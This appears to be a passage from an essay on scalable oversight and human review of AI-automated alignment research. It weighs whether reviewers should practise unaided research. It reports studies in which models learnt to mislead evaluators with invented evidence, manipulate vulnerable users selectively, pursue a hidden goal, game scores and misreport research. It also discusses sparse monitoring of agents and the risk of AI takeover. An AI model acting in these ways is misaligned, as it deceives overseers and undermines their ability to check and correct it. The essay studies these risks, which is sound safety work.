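The first results with people were mixed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed judges short arguments for two competing answers to questions about a long text. The arguments did not help the judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) allowed longer exchanges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges who couldn't read the text were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive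 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without any help.

These judges were "non-experts" only because they hadn't read the text, and a debater could supply the missing information by quoting a passage. An overseer who has never run an experiment lacks skill, which is harder to pass on in a debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judges did better with debate than when answering directly if the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't, but the results were mixed on tasks without this information gap, such as maths.

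Debate may also stop working when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) had weaker models oversee stronger ones in several games. When the stronger model led by 400 points on a rating scale like the one used in chess, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in debate and 10% of the time when it had to spot malicious code. In theory, a dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can detect that it is wrong but can't find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a new form of debate designed to prevent this, but its guarantee holds only under certain assumptions about the argument.

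By 2026 people were using AI reviewers on real research. The AI reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the flaws that experts later raised, but didn't identify which ones were fatal. Hansen's team reports that OpenAI's Astra model agreed with the team's concern about the Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the 722 manuscripts. According to Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the model called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That answer didn't settle whether the proof was wrong, so she would still have needed an expert to find out.

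### Training on approval

An AI assistant may also learn to persuade people instead of helping them. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a text, or programs it had written. After the model was trained this way, people approved of more of its work, but the work was no more accurate. The rate at which they accepted wrong work rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learnt to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder for people to check.

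*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, found in experiments with simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, models learnt to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A reviewer who sampled conversations at random might easily miss this.

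Training can also make work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that a weaker model could verify. People with little time then judged the solutions more accurately. Wen and colleagues suggest similar training for research agents. These researchers can still understand the agents' ideas, and checking them takes far less time than coming up with their own. But they expect ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results.

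### Who checks the assistant?

The obvious objection to AI reviewers is that relying on them is circular, because someone still has to judge whether the reviewer is trustworthy. Overseers who can't judge research without an AI system may be no better at judging the system's reviews.

This objection is weaker when a reviewer reports a specific flaw, because a person can confirm the flaw without trusting the reviewer. But when the reviewer reports no flaws, the person has to rely on its track record.

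People can measure how often an AI reviewer misses errors by planting flaws in studies and counting how many it catches. This takes a different skill from alignment research, and a few specialists could do it for a whole company. But to be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 1% of serious errors, a laboratory would need it to catch 299 planted errors out of 299, because a reviewer that misses 1% would still catch them all about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05).

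The planted flaws also have to resemble the mistakes that agents really make. A wrong sign is easy to plant, but a plausible experiment that measures the wrong thing is much harder to invent, and probably takes skill at designing experiments. If an AI system invents the flaws, someone has to judge whether they are realistic, so the problem becomes circular again. The testers may also fail to imagine some errors, as Wen and colleagues failed to predict how their agents would game the score.

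Another approach is to test AI systems on questions whose answers the testers already know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for example, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions whose answers human researchers had found but not published. Similar tests could show whether an AI reviewer accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct but unexpected one.

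However, these tests can't include the questions that matter most, such as whether a much more capable system is safe, because nobody knows the answers yet. A reviewer might do well on every known question and fail on a new one. The supply of questions is also limited. The researchers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had spent months on each answer, and future models may learn an answer in training once it is published. If people stopped doing alignment research themselves, they would have fewer new answers that didn't come from the AI systems they were testing.

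## How much slower research would practice be worth?

When reviewers do research by hand, they have less time to check the agents' work. How much this delays results depends on what limits the programme's speed. In a review-bound programme, where the limit is the hours skilled people have for checking, an hour of unaided work by a reviewer delays the next result by an hour of review. If the programme is waiting for computing power instead, the reviewer can practise for an hour and delay almost nothing.

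### Is research waiting for reviewers?

As research is automated, review tends to limit its speed. This follows from Amdahl's law in computing, by which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose a study takes 90 hours to produce and 10 to check. If agents cut production to one hour, the study takes 11 hours, 10 of them spent on checking. An extra hour of checking would have lengthened the original 100-hour study by 1%, but it lengthens the 11-hour study by 9%. Taking reviewers away from review therefore slows research by a larger proportion as agents get faster.

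Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its own code review was already a bottleneck. Its staff also had far more ideas than they could pursue, so they had too little time to choose between projects.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a newer figure from Anthropic, which reported that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person. But someone who runs several sessions at once will leave most of them waiting even if they never take a break, and a session may be waiting for an instruction rather than a review. The figure suggests that human attention is scarce, but it doesn't measure how much of the delay comes from checking Claude's work.

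Both sources describe AI development in general. Alignment research probably varies in whether computing power or people limit its speed. Software scored the agents that Chen and colleagues tested, so extra computing power would have sped them up more than extra reviewers. People do most of the work in an overall safety assessment, so extra reviewers would help more there.

### How one company stopped waiting

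The most detailed evidence about review under pressure comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague would normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

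The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
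| A human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

People still reviewed more pull requests than before, about 2.4 times as many, an estimate that multiplies the growth in volume by the fall in coverage. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Towards the end of the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

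Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that this measure misses many defects. A software company can also reverse a bad change after finding it, whereas a laboratory that has deployed a dangerous model may not be able to.

Human review limited this company's pace only while the company required it. If it had spent a tenth of its review hours on practice instead, it might have kept its pace, but the share of changes with a human comment might have fallen from 21% to about 19%. A laboratory under similar pressure could also make time for practice by leaving some studies unchecked instead of delaying its research for months.

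In safety monitoring, agents already mostly keep working while people review a sample of what they do. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside leading AI companies, and no more than about one transcript in a million on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If the reviewers spent a tenth of their time practising research, they would read about 45 transcripts a week instead of 50, and research would continue at the same speed. They could skip the five least urgent transcripts, and reading the rest slightly better might make up for the loss.

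### A break-even rule

When research does have to wait for reviewers, a laboratory can compare the benefit of practice with the risk from the delay. The benefit is a lower chance of relying on a false safety assessment, one that says a system is safe when it isn't. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated alignment could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". Delay can also be dangerous, for example if it gives a less careful developer time to build a powerful system first. If both harms are equally bad, practice is worthwhile when:

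fall in the chance of relying on a false assessment > months of delay × risk added by each month

Suppose a research programme is limited only by review time and would take T months if reviewers spent all their hours on review. If they spend a share f of those hours practising instead, it takes T / (1 − f) months.

These figures are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose a 12-month programme gives 10% of its review hours to practice, and so takes 12 / 0.9 = 13.3 months. If each month of delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, the delay adds about 0.27 points. To be worth the delay, practice must cut the chance of relying on a false assessment by at least that much. If that chance starts at 5%, it must fall to 4.73% or lower, which means preventing at least about one in 19 of the false assessments the laboratory would otherwise rely on.

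If only a fifth of the staff practise, and each spends a tenth of their review hours on it, the programme loses 2% of its review time. The delay is then about a week, and practice needs to cut the chance by only about 0.05 percentage points to be worth it.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example in which everyone practises | Delay | Necessary fall in the chance of a false assessment |
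|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 months | 0.27 points |
| Review holds up only half of the programme | 0.7 months | 0.13 points |
| Each month of delay adds 1 point of risk | 1.3 months | 1.33 points |
| A false assessment does a tenth as much harm on average | 1.3 months | 2.67 points |

The last row matters because relying on a false assessment won't always lead to disaster. The system might be only mildly misaligned, or someone might notice the problem before it did much damage. If that happens nine times out of ten, practice has to prevent more than half of the false assessments in this example to be worth the delay.

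Practice might also make reviewers faster. If it let them check 11% more work per hour, the programme would still finish on time even if they spent a tenth of their hours practising.

The rule changes if the laboratory won't move its deadline. Reviewers then check a tenth fewer studies, and if the laboratory relies on the unchecked ones anyway, the errors in them go uncaught. To catch as many errors as before, reviewers must catch about 11% more per study (1 / 0.9). The BMJ reviewers who found an average of 2.58 of nine planted errors would have to find about 2.87. That seems achievable, though training barely helped those reviewers. Reviewers who already caught nine errors in ten would have to catch every one. So with a fixed deadline, practice can help most where reviewers miss many errors.

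### The numbers nobody has

A laboratory can choose how many hours to spend on practice, and could learn from its records how long studies wait for review. It has much less evidence about the other inputs.

Nobody knows how often developers would rely on a false safety assessment, with or without practice, partly because nobody has published a test of how well human reviewers at leading AI companies detect problems in agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Apollo tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in agents' records, but they found no comparable public test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of that human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Other industries routinely run such tests. In American airports, for example, the Transportation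 Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to measure how often screeners notice them.

A test like this would give a laboratory only some of the information it needs to apply the rule. The laboratory would still need to know whether practice improved the results, and how often a missed flaw changes the overall assessment. A reviewer might miss a flaw in a study that hardly matters, or find every other flaw in ten studies but miss a false assumption they all share.

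The risk from a month of delay is even harder to estimate. Anthropic says that slowing AI development would probably be good if it gave society more time to prepare, but that it could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. In the first case, a delay might lower the risk, and practice would be worthwhile even if it improved checking only slightly. The risk also depends on what the company delays. It may lose ground to rivals if it holds back a new model until reviewers finish, but if it keeps making its models more capable while alignment research falls behind, it keeps its lead and knows less about whether they are safe.

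Any precise answer to how much practice is worth therefore relies on guesses for several of the most important numbers. The rule still helps show what people disagree about. Two researchers might agree that practice prevents one false assessment in 20 but disagree about practice regimes because one expects delay to be five times as dangerous as the other does.

### Rivals and a short window

The case against accepting a delay is that other developers won't wait. If a company three months ahead of its closest rival held back its models until the checking was done, a delay of 1.3 months would use up almost half its lead. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single company would mainly change who is in front. Competition also makes companies want to remove human steps altogether. Pistillo and colleagues quote companies' expectation that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI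 itself" once models help build their successors.

A delay could also come at the worst time. In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said that once AI had almost fully automated AI research, progress that might otherwise take ten years or more could happen in a year or two, or even six months. She would use that period to move as much AI labour as possible from building more capable systems to protective work, including alignment and defences against new diseases. Her plan depends on the period lasting, by default, at least six months or a year, so that people have time to use it.

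Cotra also said that overseers would face a dilemma, because checking everything the AI systems do "bottlenecks our progress", but relying on their work without good reason could give them the power to take over. If overseers spent a tenth of their review hours on practice over six months, they would lose the equivalent of about 18 days of checking when it was most needed.

This is a good argument against practising during such a period, but it also makes practising beforehand more valuable. Reviewers whose skills were strong at the start could stop practising for six months, and experienced people's skills probably wouldn't fade much in that time. But it is hard to know when the period has begun, and a company that expected it to begin each quarter might keep postponing practice.

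*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes forecasts that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. Those forecasts assume that AI systems' capability limits alignment research, so more capable systems will do more of it just as the risks grow. The paper argues that structural barriers are the main limit and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

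The software company's experience is some evidence for this view. It put no limit on spending on AI tools, yet it took ten months to roughly double its output per developer, and it rebuilt its review process in that time. But ten months is within the forecast period, and people may need to adjust less to later agents.

If institutions are the main limit, giving up some review hours this year does less harm, because the research won't have to be done in a few months. Training people to judge agents' work may also be part of the capacity that alignment research needs. But other ways of building capacity, such as hiring more reviewers or keeping better records, might help more than practice.

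Regularly working without AI may also make researchers slower when they do use it, because they get less experience with it. In a study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising as they used it more. But the heaviest users may simply have been the most productive people, and spending a tenth of one's hours without AI is unlikely to make much difference.

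### What laboratories get back

The examples so far treat the hours spent on practice as lost, but researchers also produce results while they practise. Those results will seldom add much if the researcher is searching for a higher benchmark score, because agents usually do that better and more cheaply. Unaided work is worth more on open-ended questions like those the agents failed to answer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

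Researchers can also practise on work that needs checking anyway. Someone could take a study that a safety assessment depends on, read only its question, and design and run their own experiment before looking at the agent's version. The laboratory would learn something important if the two results disagreed. If half of all practice hours replaced checking that people would have done anyway, the 12-month programme would lose 5% of its review time instead of 10%. The delay would be about 19 days, and practice would have to cut the chance of a false assessment by 0.13 percentage points to justify it.

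Practice also protects against having to relearn the skill in a hurry, as the nuclear weapons laboratories' exercises do. Suppose a laboratory discovered that its agents had misreported their research, and had to stop for six months while its staff relearnt how to do the work. If practice removed a 10% chance of such a stop, it would save 0.6 months on average, a little under half of the delay caused by having everyone practise. The chance would have to be about 22% for this saving alone to justify the delay. If only a fifth of the staff practised, a 4% chance would be enough, provided that they could take over the work.

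In an emergency, a lack of reviewers may be a bigger problem than a lack of skill. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 alerts and people could review only about 50 a week, clearing them would take years. If reviewers used their practice time to review alerts, the rate would rise to about 56 a week. They could probably work faster in a crisis, but a laboratory worried about such a backlog should also plan for extra reviewers.

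### Delays that companies have already accepted

Having everyone practise would delay the 12-month programme by about six weeks, and having a fifth of the staff practise would delay it by one week. AI companies have recently accepted delays of a similar length for other reasons. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of models it planned to deploy, with the pause lasting two weeks, and had kept its largest planned run of that type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a post the same month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

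Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for an "extra year or two", which is 9 to 18 times as long as the six-week delay. Someone who thinks a slowdown that long would make AI safer can't easily object to six weeks just because it is a delay, though they might have better uses for the time.

However, the pauses mostly held back more capable models, while a practice regime would slow the research meant to make models safe. The pauses were also temporary, whereas practice would take time every year. Amodei wants other developers to slow down as well, so his proposal wouldn't simply give rivals the lead.

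A company can also justify stopping more easily after something has visibly gone wrong. By the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote, agents had tried to hack government websites and other companies. A reviewer who has become worse at noticing flawed experiments raises no such alarm. The pauses show that companies can tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but not that they would accept one every year to prevent errors they can't see.

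### Cheaper forms of practice

A laboratory can choose something between having everyone practise and having nobody practise. The table compares some options using the same invented 12-month programme and 0.2 points of risk a month.

| Option | Review time lost | Delay | Necessary fall in the chance of a false assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone practises for a tenth of their review hours | 10% | 41 days | 0.27 points |
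| Everyone does so, but half of it replaces ordinary checking | 5% | 19 days | 0.13 points |
| Everyone practises, but only in fuzzy areas that take up a third of review time | 3.3% | 13 days | 0.08 points |
| Only a fifth of the staff practise | 2% | 7 days | 0.05 points |
| Auditors test understanding first | 0.8% | 3 days | 0.02 points |

If only a fifth of the staff practise, the laboratory loses less time, but it may also get only a fifth of the benefit. When every reviewer checks a random selection of studies, the practised reviewers will see only a fifth of them, so each hour of practice brings about the same benefit as it would if everyone practised. Each hour brings more if the practised reviewers check the studies that matter most, or if colleagues ask them about results that look suspicious. Those reviewers could also practise more. If they spent half their review hours practising,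 the programme would lose as much time as it would if every reviewer spent a tenth.

But a small group could become too dependent on a few people. Members may leave, and if they all trained together, they may overlook the same errors. The laboratory could rotate some of the places so that more staff keep some experience, as long as each person stays long enough to learn the current methods.

Researchers would save time by practicing only in fuzzy areas, such as interpreting results, rather than on work that software can check. Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to solve many of the problems with evaluating research that resembles ordinary science, so practice may add less there too. In the fuzzy areas, researchers could work through an experiment's raw results and write their own conclusion before reading the agent's.

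But the boundary between the two kinds of work can move. Chen and colleagues say that people have to adjust benchmarks for each model as the tasks become too easy. They also didn't test whether their agents' improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Someone has to notice when a score stops being reliable, so a laboratory would need to keep some people in practice even on work it considered well measured. But on fuzzy tasks where experts' judgement is systematically flawed, practice may just make people more confident in the same mistakes.

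The least time-consuming option in the table is to test whether people understand the work before making anyone practise. Bodkin and colleagues expect that sampling a company's work for comprehension audits would add only "modest process overhead". Suppose a laboratory has 100 reviewers who each check research for ten hours a week, or 13,000 hours a quarter in total. Spending a tenth of that time on practice would take 1,300 hours, while seventeen 90-minute audit meetings with four contributors each would take 102. The 102 hours exclude the auditors' own work, any preparation by the contributors, and the time lost if a failed audit stops a release.

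Starting with tests means people practise only if there is a problem to fix. But someone can pass an audit of understanding and still not notice a flawed experiment, so the laboratory would also have to test whether reviewers can find errors. It would have to do this often, because by the time a test shows that most reviewers have lost the skill, few people may be left who can teach it. Keeping a small group in practice from the start would make it safer to wait for test results before asking anyone else to practise.
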